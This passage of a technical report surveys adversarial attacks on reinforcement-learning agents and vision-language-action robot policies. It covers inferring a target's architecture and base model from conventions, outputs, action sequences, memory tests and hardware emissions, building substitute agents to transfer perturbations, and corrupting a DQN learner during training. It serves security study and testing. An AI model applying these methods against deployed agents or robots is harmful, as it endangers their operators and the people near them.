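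A speech recording can be any length, and the meaning of a sound depends on the sounds before it. A recurrent network suits speech because it has a memory of earlier input and applies the same weights at each moment, much as a convolutional network applies the same weights across space. When Behzadan and Munir were writing, a recurrent network was therefore the natural guess for speech.

Transformers have since weakened the link between input and family. A developer can cut a picture into patches, a sentence into word fragments and a recording into short slices, convert each piece into a list of numbers called a token, and feed all the tokens to the same kind of network. But a transformer has fewer built-in assumptions about its input, so it usually needs more data. It therefore appeals most to developers who have an enormous dataset or can start from a network already trained on one. Robot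 builders can often start from such a network, but someone training an agent from scratch on one video game usually can't.

### How the convention holds up in 2025 and 2026

For game frames, a convolutional network is still a good guess. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) describe the Impala encoder, a convolutional network from 2018, as the standard in recent work. They use it on Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels for every episode. *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026) uses a larger version for Atari. The best-known exception is Gato, which DeepMind trained on Atari games, text and robot data together. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), Gato turns every kind of input into tokens and processes them in a single sequence with one transformer.

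The guess is also good for joint angles and other short lists of measurements, partly because popular software has the convention built in, and developers who accept the defaults get the network an attacker would guess. According to the Stable Baselines documentation page *Policy Networks*, the library's convolutional policies are for images only and its fully connected ones are for other features, such as robot joints. The library's successor, Stable-Baselines3, also passes vector observations to a fully connected network. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents one algorithm for many kinds of task, and its code passes images through four convolutional layers and vectors through three fully connected ones.

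The rule does much worse on robots that act on camera images and written instructions. Many of these now run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a vision-language model, trained on images and text from the web, that has been trained further to output robot actions. *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) lists the components of 35 VLAs that use a single system for understanding and acting. Of the 25 with a separately named image encoder, only LEO relies on a purely convolutional one. Most of the others use CLIP, SigLIP or DINOv2, which are normally vision transformers.

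Some robots still use convolutional networks to process camera images. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* lists ResNet, a convolutional network, alongside the vision transformer as the most common ways to process images, and adds that developers often train ResNet from scratch. The kind of instruction a robot takes may therefore be a better clue to its architecture than its camera. A robot that follows free-form sentences very probably contains a transformer, while an arm that repeats one task from a camera image may well not.

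For text input, a transformer is now the obvious guess, and Shao and colleagues list few exceptions. One is RoboMamba, which uses Mamba, a network whose computation grows only in proportion to sequence length.

Few published agents take in raw sound, so there is little evidence on speech. VLAS, a VLA that accepts spoken commands, extracts speech features with the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and passes them to a language model. Both are transformers, so an attacker who guessed "recurrent" would have been wrong. One example isn't enough to estimate how often that guess would fail, but there is little reason to keep the old rule for speech. A voice-controlled robot may also transcribe the command first, in which case its policy receives only text.

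The network family is harder to guess in partly observed settings, where the current observation leaves out something the agent needs. Memory would help there, but developers often do without it. Only one of the 14 algorithms in Stable-Baselines3's *RL Algorithms* is a recurrent version. Robots rarely have a complete view of their surroundings, yet *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, reports that most VLAs use only the current time step. Long histories take a lot of computation to process, and a policy trained on them can rely on cues that don't cause the right action. Navigation is different because the right move depends on where the robot has already been. Five of the seven navigation models the survey compares in detail add past observations or extra camera views.

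### What the input leaves open

A correct guess about the family still leaves most of the architecture unknown. The next table shows how much agents with image input can differ. Most of the figures come from Trumpp and colleagues.

| Detail | Examples among agents that work from images |
|---|---|
| Depth | 3 convolutional layers in the standard Atari network, 15 in Impala, 20 in the enlarged Impala |
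| Width | 16, 32 and 32 filters per layer in Impala's three groups of layers, or two to four times as many in wider versions |
| Frame stacking | 4 frames for Atari, 3 for the simulated robots of DMControl, none for Procgen |
| Preprocessing | 84 × 84 grey pixels for Atari, 84 × 84 in colour for DMControl, 64 × 64 in colour for Procgen |
| Memory | none in the standard Atari network, a recurrent layer in some other game agents |
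| Output | one value per action from a Q-network, action probabilities from a PPO agent |

The recurrent layer is especially easy to miss. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (2025) describes an agent for the survival game Craftax-classic that receives one 63 × 63 colour image at a time. The image passes through an Impala network and then a recurrent layer, and the agent uses the outputs of both to choose its action. An attacker who saw only the images would have no reason to guess this design over a plain convolutional one.

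Agents with the same input and identical convolutional layers can still differ a lot in size. *Impoola* (2025) examines a double-width version of Impala that turns a 64 × 64 image into 64 maps of 8 × 8 numbers and feeds all 4,096 numbers to the next layer. That layer holds 1,048,832 of the network's 1,441,680 parameters. The Impoola design averages each map to a single number, so the next layer receives 64 numbers and needs only 16,640 parameters. This reduces the network's total to about 409,000.

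An attacker who recognises the benchmark can guess several of these details from convention. The 84 × 84 Atari format dates from 2013, when the available software for running convolutions on graphics chips expected square inputs, and later researchers kept it. Knowing that the target is an Atari agent is therefore much more useful than knowing only that it receives images. This convention may be weakening, because Trumpp and colleagues trained agents on the same games at resolutions from 48 × 48 to 112 × 112 and found that higher resolutions can improve performance considerably, which gives developers a reason to abandon the old sizes.

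Robot policies vary most at the output. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* describes seven designs that turn images and instructions directly into actions. Some output an action as a series of discrete tokens, as a language model outputs words. Others use diffusion or flow matching, which start from random numbers and refine them into a movement over several steps. OpenVLA, an open robot policy with 7 billion parameters, outputs discrete tokens one at a time. OpenVLA-OFT has the same image encoders and language model but outputs continuous numbers all at once. Kadam and Parsa report that this makes its throughput 26 times higher. The type of output matters to an attacker because a gradient attack works backwards from the output.

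### From a network family to a public base model

Nearly all VLAs are transformers, so guessing the family doesn't help an attacker much. It is more useful to guess which public model the developer started from. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng et al., 2026) studies an attacker who downloads that model and computes perturbations on it without access to the robot's policy. Two of the targets, OpenVLA and UniVLA, come from the vision-language model Prismatic-7B, and the third, π0.5, comes from PaliGemma-3B. The researchers assume that the attacker already knows which model the target came from, and their attack on OpenVLA did much less damage when they used the wrong one.

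A base model is more useful to an attacker than a family name because it comes with trained parameters. As the previous section showed, an untrained network of exactly the right shape would match only about half the signs of the target's gradient. A public base model already contains many of the features the target uses to process a scene. Pang and colleagues expect these features to survive further training on robot data in most cases, because that data is far smaller and narrower than the original web data.

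How much of the public base model stays unchanged in the policy depends on the developer. SmolVLA, a small open policy, keeps its vision-language model frozen and trains only the part that produces actions. Anyone who downloads the same base model then has an exact copy of most of the policy's parameters. Pang and colleagues call their attacker blackbox, but in this report's terms that attacker would have greybox knowledge of a policy with a frozen base. By contrast, training π0.5 changed a large share of PaliGemma's parameters, so an attacker learns less about that policy from the public copy.

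There are many candidates. *VLM4VLA* (2026) tests nine vision-language models from three series: two versions of PaliGemma, six Qwen models and Kosmos-2. According to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), the base models of recent VLAs range from 500 million to 7 billion parameters, and most have between 2 and 4 billion. That project starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, and *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) also describes Qwen3-VL as an increasingly important choice.

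The name of a robot policy doesn't always identify its base. NVIDIA has released four versions of GR00T, its model for humanoid robots, and Kadam and Parsa list a different base for each: Eagle-2, Eagle 2.5, a variant of Cosmos-Reason-2B, and Cosmos-Reason2-2B. NVIDIA itself uses two names for the third base in its notes, possibly for the same model. *VLA-Adapter* (2025) applies one method to three bases, one built on a 0.5-billion-parameter language model and two on 7-billion-parameter models. An attacker therefore needs the version and configuration as well as the name.

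Some policies are not built on a public vision-language model. *VLA Foundry* (2026) describes two policies with the same action component design, one trained from scratch and the other built on Qwen3-VL. The second performed better, which helps explain why so many developers start from a public model. *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping* (2026) starts from VGGT, a model that infers three-dimensional structure from images, and adds a separate text encoder. DreamZero, which Kadam and Parsa discuss, builds on a video generation model. Google's Gemini Robotics builds on Gemini, whose parameters are not public, so an attacker who correctly guessed the base model still could not download it.

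### Putting a probability on the guess

An attacker, or a tester playing that role, can turn these conventions into numbers in four steps:

1. List the candidate designs, including "something else" if the list may be incomplete.
2. Count how often each appears in a sample of comparable published agents.
3. Take one further clue and estimate how likely it would be under each candidate.
4. Multiply each count by that likelihood, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1.

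Steps 3 and 4 are Bayes' rule. If H is one candidate and the sum runs over all of them,

P(H | clue) = P(clue | H) P(H) / Σ P(clue | H′) P(H′)

An unknown agent that plays Pong could be a convolutional network without memory, a convolutional network with a recurrent layer, or a transformer. CleanRL, a collection of programs for training agents, lists nine programs for Atari under the algorithms PPO and DQN. One is labeled LSTM, which is recurrent, and the other eight can count as convolutional without memory. None is a transformer, but the transformer Gato can play Atari, so a probability of zero would be wrong. Adding 1 to every count avoids the zero and gives 9, 2 and 1, or probabilities of 75%, 17% and 8%.

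Now suppose the attacker learns that the agent receives a single frame at a time. One frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so few developers would combine it with a network that has no memory. For illustration, say the probability of single-frame input is 0.1 for a convolutional network without memory, 0.8 for one with a recurrent layer and 0.5 for a transformer. Multiplying these by the prior weights of 9, 2 and 1 gives 0.9, 1.6 and 0.5. Dividing each by their total of 3 gives probabilities of 30%, 53% and 17%, so the recurrent design is now the best guess.

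The same method works for the base model of a VLA. Shao and colleagues list 62 single-system and dual-system policies. Judging by the listed components, 16 use OpenVLA, Prismatic or the same combination of parts, 14 use PaliGemma, its components or its descendant π0, 7 use a Qwen model, and 25 use something else. If the robot's data sheet gives a control rate of 50 commands per second, that favours the PaliGemma group, because Kadam and Parsa report about 6 per second for OpenVLA and up to 50 for π0. The likelihoods in the next table are again illustrative.

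| Base model | Policies in the sample | Probability before the clue | Likelihood of 50 commands per second (illustrative) | Probability after the clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA or Prismatic | 16 | 26% | 0.1 | 8% |
| PaliGemma or π0 | 14 | 23% | 0.6 | 41% |
| Qwen | 7 | 11% | 0.4 | 14% |
| Other | 25 | 40% | 0.3 | 37% |

The attacker would download PaliGemma first, but that guess would still more likely than not be wrong, so it makes sense to check it against the robot's behaviour before building an attack on it.

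The choice of sample can affect the guess as much as the clue does. Shao and colleagues include only policies built on large vision-language models, so their tables can't show how many robots use anything else. Many of the 16 policies in the first group are researchers' modifications of OpenVLA, which may be poor evidence of what companies install in commercial robots. The sample also predates much of the recent move to Qwen3-VL. Doubling the Qwen count to 14 to allow for that would raise Qwen's final probability from 14% to 24% and lower PaliGemma's from 41% to 36%.

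Clues about the network may not be independent. Smaller models tend to run faster, for example, so an attacker who already knew the control rate and then learned that the policy had 3 billion parameters could not multiply in the likelihoods for that size as if the control rate were unknown. That would count much of the same evidence twice and make the guess look more reliable than it is.

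## Checking the guess from behaviour and physical traces

An attacker can check a guess about the architecture against the target's outputs, its behaviour over time, the signals its hardware gives off, and public documents. Researchers have tested most of these sources on image classifiers or language models, and only a few on reinforcement learning agents.

### What a classifier's answers reveal

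*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) describes a "metamodel", a classifier that predicts how another network was built from that network's answers. The researchers trained 10,000 convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits, dropped those with an accuracy below 98%, and combined some of the rest into ensembles. They trained the metamodel on 5,000 of the resulting classifiers and tested it on 1,000 others.

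The metamodel predicts twelve attributes. Eight describe the architecture: the activation function, the filter size, the numbers of convolutional layers, fully connected layers and parameters, and whether the network uses dropout, max pooling or an ensemble. The other four are the training algorithm, the batch size, how much data was used in training, and which portion of the data it was. With 100 ordinary digit images as queries, the metamodel was right 73.4% of the time on average, against 34.9% for random guessing. Optimising the query images as well raised this to 80.1%.

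These figures assume that the attacker sees the probability the target gives to every digit. With less to go on, the same method does much worse:

| What the attacker sees for each of the 100 images | Average accuracy, 12 attributes | Accuracy on the number of convolutional layers (2, 3 or 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 34.9% | 33.3% |
| The most likely digit | 39.5% | 38.9% |
| The least likely digit | 54.4% | 48.9% |
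| All ten digits in order of likelihood | 69.7% | 63.0% |
| The probability of every digit | 73.4% | 67.1% |

An agent normally shows only its chosen action, which corresponds to the row for the most likely digit. Accuracy in that row is barely above chance because good classifiers nearly always agree on the top answer. When the Pong agent moves up, an observer learns that "up" had the highest value but not that "stay" was only 0.1 behind. An attacker who can submit artificial images can do better. Oh and colleagues reached an average accuracy of 52.7%, and 94.8% for max pooling, using one specially optimised image per attribute and seeing only the top digit.

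They also identified the family of ImageNet photo classifiers with 90.4% accuracy from 100 queries, compared with 20% by chance. However, all five families in that test (SqueezeNet, VGG, VGG with batch normalisation, ResNet and DenseNet) are convolutional, so the result doesn't show that outputs can distinguish a convolutional network from a recurrent one or a transformer.

An accuracy figure like this can serve as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. If the 9.6% of errors are spread evenly over the four wrong families, the test returns each of them 2.4% of the time. If the test returns a family that the attacker had considered only 5% likely, the probability of that family rises to 0.05 × 0.904 / (0.05 × 0.904 + 0.95 × 0.024), or about 66%, which leaves about a one-in-three chance that the result is wrong.

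The method also depends on knowing the target's training data. In *DREAM*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained the example networks on cartoons, then tried to identify the architecture of targets trained on cartoons, photos or sketches. Accuracy was about 80% for the cartoon targets and about 40% for the others, close to random guessing. Their own method trains the example networks on several datasets and looks for patterns in the outputs that hold across all of them. On targets trained on a different dataset, its accuracy averaged 48% to 57%, against 39.8% by chance. For the number of convolutional layers, accuracy was only 38% to 44%, against 33% by chance.

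Both papers deal only with classifiers. Someone attacking an Atari agent could avoid the data problem by training example agents in the same emulator, but this would take much more computing time. A digit classifier takes about five minutes to train. If an agent took one day on one graphics processor (GPU), training 5,000 would take nearly 14 years of GPU time.

### Recognising the training algorithm from a sequence of actions

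A sequence of actions contains more information than the same actions considered separately, because it shows how the agent responds as a situation develops. In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) use such sequences to identify an agent's training algorithm, as a first step towards imitating the agent. Their attacker watches the agent in its normal environment, without altering its observations or seeing its action probabilities.

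For each of five algorithms (DQN, PPO, A2C, ACER and ACKTR), the researchers selected 50 agents that performed well and recorded 50 action sequences from each. They did this for Pong and for Cart-Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. They then trained a recurrent network to identify the algorithm from 200 consecutive actions. Its accuracy on Cart-Pole was 82.4%, against 20% by chance, ranging from 54% for ACER to 99% for PPO. Accuracy was higher on Pong, where the agent has six actions instead of two.

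The 82.4% figure probably overstates how well the classifier would do on an unfamiliar agent. Chen and colleagues split the recorded sequences at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, so nearly every agent must have contributed to both. The classifier could therefore score well by recognising individual agents' habits. When the researchers compared action probabilities, they found that agents trained separately with the same algorithm behave quite differently.

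The researchers also tested the classifier on targets trained with different settings from the original agents. Accuracy was 78% to 80% when they changed the learning rate or doubled the training time, and 71.6% when they added a hidden layer to the target's network. These results are still far above chance and are better estimates of how the method would do on a new agent. However, the classifier can only choose among five algorithms, so it will misidentify an agent trained with any other.

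An attacker who knows the algorithm knows what kind of output the network has, and may also be able to guess the number of layers if the developer kept a library's defaults. In the Cart-Pole experiments, the default DQN network had one hidden layer and the other four had two. Guessing the number of layers this way again relies on convention, since Chen and colleagues did not try to infer it from behaviour.

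### A test for memory

Whether an agent has a recurrent layer is hard to guess from its input, but a tester who can choose the observations can look for signs of one. The idea is to show the agent the same current frame after different histories and compare its actions. For the Pong agent, the test could go like this:

1. Reset the agent and play it a recording in which the ball rises to the middle of the screen. Note its action on the last frame.
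2. Reset it and play a recording in which the ball falls to the same spot, ending on exactly the same frame. Note its action again.
3. Repeat both recordings to see how much the action varies by chance.

If the agent consistently moves up after the first recording and down after the second, some part of the system must retain earlier frames. That part could be a recurrent layer or a frame stack. A stack of four frames shows the ball rising in one case and falling in the other, so even a convolutional network with no memory of its own receives different inputs.

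To tell a frame stack from a recurrent network, the tester makes the last k frames of both recordings identical and gradually increases k. If the network uses a stack of four frames, the difference must disappear at k = 4, because the network then receives the same input both times. A recurrent network can carry information forward from any earlier frame, so the difference may persist, though it will often fade. The table shows what to expect if the agent receives every frame.

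| Design | Only the current frame identical | Last 4 frames identical | Last 16 frames identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, current frame only | same action | same action | same action |
| Convolutional, stack of 4 frames | can differ | same action | same action |
| Transformer that reads the last 16 frames | can differ | can differ | same action |
| Current frame only, but plans 10 actions at a time | can differ | can differ | same action |
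| Recurrent | can differ | can differ | can differ |

Many Atari agents use only every fourth game frame, so a stack of four reaches back 12 or 13 game frames. A tester who stopped at k = 4 would mistake that stack for a recurrent layer.

The test measures how much history the agent uses. It doesn't directly identify the network family, because the transformer in the table behaves like a long frame stack. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) defines a robot policy as a function of an instruction and a length-H history of observations. For such a policy, the test would estimate H.

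Many robots also plan several actions at once, which complicates the test. *FoveaVLA* (2026) describes controllers that carry out the first w actions of a plan before taking a new observation. If w is 10, a robot may still be acting on an observation from nine steps earlier, which looks like memory. To rule this out, the tester can time the last frame to coincide with a new plan, or keep at least w frames identical. If the policy also stacks n frames, w + n − 1 identical frames are enough.

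Testing an agent that picks its actions at random from learned probabilities takes repeated trials. Chen and colleagues compare two such agents by sampling 100 actions from each in the same state, and a tester can use the same method to compare one agent's actions after two different histories. If the agent moves up 80 times out of 100 after one history and 55 times after the other, the gap is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The tester has to reset the agent and replay the full history for each sample, because showing the last frame again would change a recurrent agent's memory.

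A difference that remains after a long identical stretch is strong evidence of memory, but finding no difference is much weaker evidence against it. The agent may have a recurrent layer but not need it for that frame, or its memory may shift the action values without changing which is highest. The tester should therefore try many frames. If memory changed the action on 5% of frames, it would take 59 independently chosen frames to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one change.

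In the earlier Pong example, the probabilities were 30% for a convolutional network without memory, 53% for one with a recurrent layer and 17% for a transformer. If the actions still differed after a long stretch of identical input, that would rule out the memoryless design. Assuming the other two were equally likely to give that result, the probabilities would become 76% for the recurrent design and 24% for the transformer.

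### Signals from the hardware

A processor's timing, memory use, power consumption and electromagnetic emissions depend on the calculations it performs. These signals can reveal an architecture even when the outputs don't. According to *Guess My Weight* (2026), earlier studies used timing to learn about activation functions, and power or electromagnetic measurements to identify layer types. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) reports that the signals can also reveal the number of layers and the sizes of filters, though layers are harder to count on hardware that does many calculations in parallel.

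For years, these methods required close access. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that attacks through memory caches or performance counters typically need malicious software on the same machine as the target. Physical attacks needed a sensor on the GPU's power cable or even an opened chip. The paper's system, ModelSpy, picks up radio emissions from up to 6 metres away, including through walls. The attacker sends no queries and needs no prior knowledge of the network, although ModelSpy works best if the attacker knows which GPU the network runs on.

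In tests on five consumer GPUs, ModelSpy identified the number and types of layers with 97.6% accuracy and their settings with 94.0%. The types include convolutional, recurrent and transformer layers, so identifying them gives much more direct evidence of the network family than the outputs do. A full reconstruction may still contain mistakes. If each setting had an independent 94% chance of being right, an attacker would recover all the settings of a ten-setting network only about 54% of the time.

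*"Energon"* (2025) uses a GPU's power draw and temperature to classify pretrained vision transformers. It identified the model family with 84.75% average accuracy, and then the number of attention heads (parallel units that weigh the parts of the input against each other) with 100% accuracy for models from Meta and Google. Many robot policies contain a vision transformer, so this method could help an attacker narrow down which image encoder a policy uses.

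None of these results comes from a reinforcement learning agent. They should carry over to some extent, because a convolutional layer performs the same calculations whether its network labels photos or plays Pong. The architecture of a small agent may be harder to infer, since a policy with two layers of 64 units runs almost instantly and may not need a GPU. The attacker must also get near the computer, which rules out anyone who only watches the Pong agent on a video stream.

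Some physical attacks also recover parameters, which would turn a blackbox attacker into a whitebox one. *BarraCUDA* extracts the parameters of convolutional networks from Nvidia Jetson devices, small computers that developers often build into robots, but its attacker has full physical control of the device. *Kraken* (2026) considers a language model that a developer has adapted from a public one by training a small set of additional weights. The attacker then has to recover only those weights from the GPU's emissions. *Kraken* assumes that the attacker has already identified the public model and doesn't test that step.

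### Public documents and known base models

If the attacker can find out a product's name, they may be able to learn most of its architecture from the documentation, without measuring anything. *FoveaVLA*, for example, describes π0.5 as a SigLIP image encoder and a Gemma language model, which together make up PaliGemma, followed by a separate component that generates movements by flow matching. But developers can change a published design. *FoveaVLA* itself builds on π0.5 and adds actions that control where the robot looks, so the original description would no longer be complete.

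When no document names the model, an attacker can try to identify it by its behaviour, which works well for language models. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using eight queries. It uses questions that different models answer differently but each model answers consistently, whatever instructions its developer has added. Asking a model for its name is much less reliable. Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model, answered that it was GPT-4, and several others answered that they were ChatGPT. *Invisible Traces* (2025) builds on LLMmap to identify the models inside applications.

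This method needs text answers, but a robot policy outputs movements. If the robot can also hold a conversation, asking it questions would identify the model that writes its replies, which may not be the one that moves the arm.

Existing fingerprints for robot policies are designed to help owners prove theft. In *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the owner hides a mark in a model before releasing it, then queries a suspect policy to see whether it descends from that model. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) looks for the owner's mark in the actions that reach the robot. An attacker who doesn't know the secret mark can't use either method to identify a base model.

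*FLARE* (2023) needs no hidden mark and works on reinforcement learning agents. It computes perturbations that change the actions of a known policy and its modified copies in the same way, but not those of independently trained policies. In its tests, stolen copies agreed with the original on 100% of actions under these perturbations, and *FLARE* never misidentified an independent policy as a copy. An attacker could in principle use the same idea to check whether a target is a copy of an agent they have downloaded. A match would give them the architecture and, if nobody had modified the copy, the parameters too. They would learn little about the architecture from a negative result, because an independently trained agent with the same layers should also fail to match.

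## Building a substitute agent and transferring the attack

An attacker without the target's parameters can compute perturbations on a substitute network and apply them to the target. The attack relies on transfer, meaning that a perturbation that misleads the substitute also misleads the target. Because the attacker designs the substitute, they can attack without being certain of the target's architecture, although this uncertainty may weaken the attack.

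### Where a substitute comes from

The most direct approach is to train another agent in the target's environment. Someone attacking the Pong agent can download the emulator, train their own Pong player and compute gradients on it. They don't have to observe the target beforehand, but training takes time. In 2017, Huang and colleagues trained each agent for about two days, which for A3C meant 200 million steps of play.

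An attacker without access to the environment can record the target and train a network to imitate it, using each recorded observation as an input and the target's action as the correct output. The network doesn't need to learn good play from scratch, because it copies an agent that already plays well. However, it is trained only on situations that the target normally gets into.

If the target's actions are hidden too, the attacker can train a network on a related task, such as predicting the next frame. Like the target, this network has to locate the ball and the paddles on the screen.

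### How closely the gradients must agree

In the worked example, an attacker with ε = 0.001 whose gradient signs match the target's on a fraction q of the inputs gets 2q − 1 times the whitebox shift of 0.282. A substitute with q = 0.6 gives a shift of 0.056, which is still about 34 times the standard deviation of the shift from random noise, at least where the target is roughly linear.

A shift of 0.056 doesn't overcome a margin of 0.1, but the attacker can compensate by increasing ε. The required ε is proportional to 1/(2q − 1), so at q = 0.6 it is five times the whitebox value, or about 0.0018 instead of 0.00036. This makes measurements of transfer very sensitive to ε. In this example, the attack through the substitute fails at ε = 0.001 and succeeds at ε = 0.002, while the whitebox attack succeeds at both.

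When the weights are unequal, it matters more which signs the substitute gets right. Suppose 1% of the inputs, those around the ball and paddles, account for half the total slope. A substitute that gets all of these signs right and only half of the others has q = 0.505, barely better than chance. But it produces half the whitebox shift, 0.141, which is enough to change the move. For an attack with an ℓ2 limit, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients replaces 2q − 1.

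### Transfer between separately trained agents

Behzadan and Munir tested transfer on individual frames, using the copies of the target's network and the similar second network described earlier. At each interval they perturbed 100 observations with FGSM and with JSMA, a method that alters a few influential pixels by larger amounts. More than 70% of the perturbations from each method also affected the second network.

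That figure may be too high for an outside attacker, because the second network learned from the target's own stored experience. It also measures changed decisions, which do not necessarily lower the return.

Huang and colleagues attacked agents over whole games and measured the return. They targeted each of their well-trained agents with perturbations computed on the other well-trained agents for the same game. Perturbations computed on the target's own network did the most damage, followed by those from another agent trained with the same algorithm, then those from an agent trained with a different algorithm. For most games, even transfer between algorithms cut the return significantly, especially at larger ε.

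The exception was the ℓ1 attack, which for most combinations of game and algorithm was nearly as effective when transferred across algorithms as with full access to the target. The unequal weights in the last example suggest why. An ℓ1 attacker puts the whole budget into a few pixels with steep slopes, and separately trained agents probably respond most similarly to those pixels. For example, any agent that follows the ball may react to a fake ball, whatever its parameters.

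All the agents had the same architecture, so these results measure only the effect of different training. The experiment also did not compare the attack with random noise, so it is unclear how much of the damage at larger ε any disturbance of the image would have caused.

### Corrupting a learner through a replica

Behzadan and Munir also used a substitute to attack an agent during its training. A DQN agent learns by comparing its estimate for the action it took with the value

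y = r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next observation and the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. Q̂ is an older copy of the agent's own network, which the agent updates at intervals. An attacker who alters s′ can therefore change the value that the agent learns from.

The attacker first trains a separate agent on the reversed reward, so that it learns to lose at Pong. They also create a replica of the target's network with random parameters. At each step of the target's training, they then do the following:

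1. Record the current observation, the target's action, the reward and the next observation.
2. Look up the move that the losing agent would make in the next observation.
3. Use the replica to find a perturbation that makes this move look best.
4. Train the replica on the recorded step, with the perturbed observation in place of the real one.
5. Pass the perturbed observation to the target.

The replica learns from the same experience as the target, including the false observations, which should help it stay similar as the target changes. The attacker also needs to estimate how often the target updates Q̂, so that the replica can update its own Q̂ at the same rate.

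In the experiment, the target was learning Pong against a simple computer opponent. Without an attack, it took about 16 hours to reach a winning average of 51%. Under attack, its reward soon fell below that of the undisturbed learner, and it kept losing for the rest of the experiment. Behzadan and Munir compared the attack only with undisturbed training, so it is unclear whether the carefully chosen perturbations did more harm than random ones would have.

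### Substitutes for an eavesdropper

Inkawhich and colleagues consider an attacker who can't practise in the target's environment. In their example, an autonomous vehicle sends camera images over a wireless network to a server running the agent, and the server sends commands back through a separate channel. An attacker might be able to intercept and alter the images but find the other signals encrypted.

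The researchers built a different substitute for each combination of signals and compared its attacks with those from a retrained agent, which requires access to the environment:

| Substitute | Signals it needs | What it predicts | Attack compared with a retrained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | frames and actions | the target's action | about as strong in all four games |
| Assessor | frames and rewards | future reward | generally needs a larger ε |
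| Psychic | frames only | the next frame | generally weaker, but about as strong in Breakout |

The psychic can learn something about the agent's behaviour without seeing its actions, because the paddle's movement between frames reveals them. It probably did best in Breakout because nothing there moves unpredictably. In Seaquest, the fish move independently of the agent, so the next frame is a less reliable indication of what the agent chose.

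The imitator's results are impressive given that Inkawhich and colleagues deliberately gave it a different architecture from the target's. But it needed a lot of data. They filled a buffer with 100,000 recorded examples, trained on it for 30 passes in batches of 64, then refilled it and repeated this until they reached 2.5 million training steps. That works out to about 53 buffers, or 5.3 million observations. At 15 decisions a second, an eavesdropper would need to record about four days of continuous play.

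Inkawhich and colleagues argue that a substitute doesn't need to make the same decisions as the target, provided it uses the input in a similar way. Formally, they want the substitute's gradient to be close to a multiple of the target's. The psychic supports this idea, since it outputs an entire image. Predicting frames helps it learn which parts of the screen matter, but doesn't ensure that its gradient points towards a worse move for the agent. That may be one reason its attacks were usually weaker.

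Before running these attacks, the researchers found that a little uniform random noise considerably lowered an ordinary agent's return. They suspect this is because Atari frames lack the noise and lighting changes found in natural images, so agents never learn to cope with them. To separate transfer from this general fragility, they attacked only agents trained with noise. This makes their results better evidence of transfer than those of Huang and colleagues.

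They also tried using only recordings to choose when to attack. One network predicted the next frame for every possible action, and the assessor estimated the value of each predicted frame. The attacker interfered only when these values differed widely. This worked much better than attacking at random times, but not as well as timing the attack with a retrained agent, which had learned through trial and error which moments matter.

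Fan and colleagues trained two networks on their 20 recorded episodes, or 6,000 steps. One predicts how an action changes the robot's next observation, and the other scores how far an observation departs from the recorded safe behaviour. They trained a substitute policy in the matching practice environment. To choose a perturbation, the attacker feeds the altered observation to the substitute, predicts the result of the substitute's action and uses the gradient to raise that result's score.

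The attack aimed to cause safety violations, so the researchers measured safety cost instead of return. In 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget, the attack raised this cost more than any other attack with the same access, including random perturbations. In 7 of those 12, it also raised the cost more than attacks that used the target's own critics. An ideal whitebox attacker could have chosen the same perturbations, so the whitebox attacks in this comparison were not the strongest possible.

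### Predicting the target's moves from recordings

Zhao and colleagues treat imitation like translation, in which a network converts one sequence into another. Their substitute has separate branches for past observations, past actions and the current observation. It combines the branches' outputs to predict the target's next action or its next ten actions.

| Game | Layers in the substitute | Accuracy, next action | Accuracy, next ten actions |
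|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | recurrent and fully connected | 93% | 83% |
| Space Invaders | convolutional, recurrent and fully connected | 86% | 82% |
| Pong | convolutional, recurrent and fully connected | 97% | 97% |

The substitute's layers follow the usual convention for each input type. Cart-Pole's input is four numbers, so the substitute has no convolutional layers. For the two Atari games, the branch for past observations has six convolutional layers and the branch for the current observation has five. Recurrent layers process the recorded history, whether or not the target has recurrent layers.

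The convention helps the attacker build a network that can process the input, though it doesn't have to match the target's network. The researchers adjusted the branches by hand until the predictions were good. They chose the history length by briefly training a version at each length up to 50 steps and keeping the most accurate one. An attacker can make all these choices using only recordings, by checking each design's predictions against the recorded actions.

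The researchers then computed FGSM and PGD perturbations on the substitute and compared them with Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to each input. On Cart-Pole, FGSM and PGD changed the target's action more often than noise of the same ℓ2 norm did, whether the target was trained with DQN, A2C or Rainbow, an extended version of DQN. But in all three games, noise lowered the return about as much as FGSM and PGD did.

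### Why changing more moves may not lower the return

These two findings are compatible because the return depends on which moves change as well as how many. Many wrong moves in Pong do not lower the return, and these attacks did not aim for the most harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues doubt that an imitator could reliably identify the worst action, since the recordings rarely or never show the target taking it.

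There is also a limit to how low an agent's score can go. Suppose the Pong agent has to make five correct moves in a row to return a ball. If noise changes 40% of its moves, it returns the ball with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If a calculated perturbation changes 70%, the probability is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. The agent loses nearly every point in both cases, even though the calculated perturbation changes far more moves.

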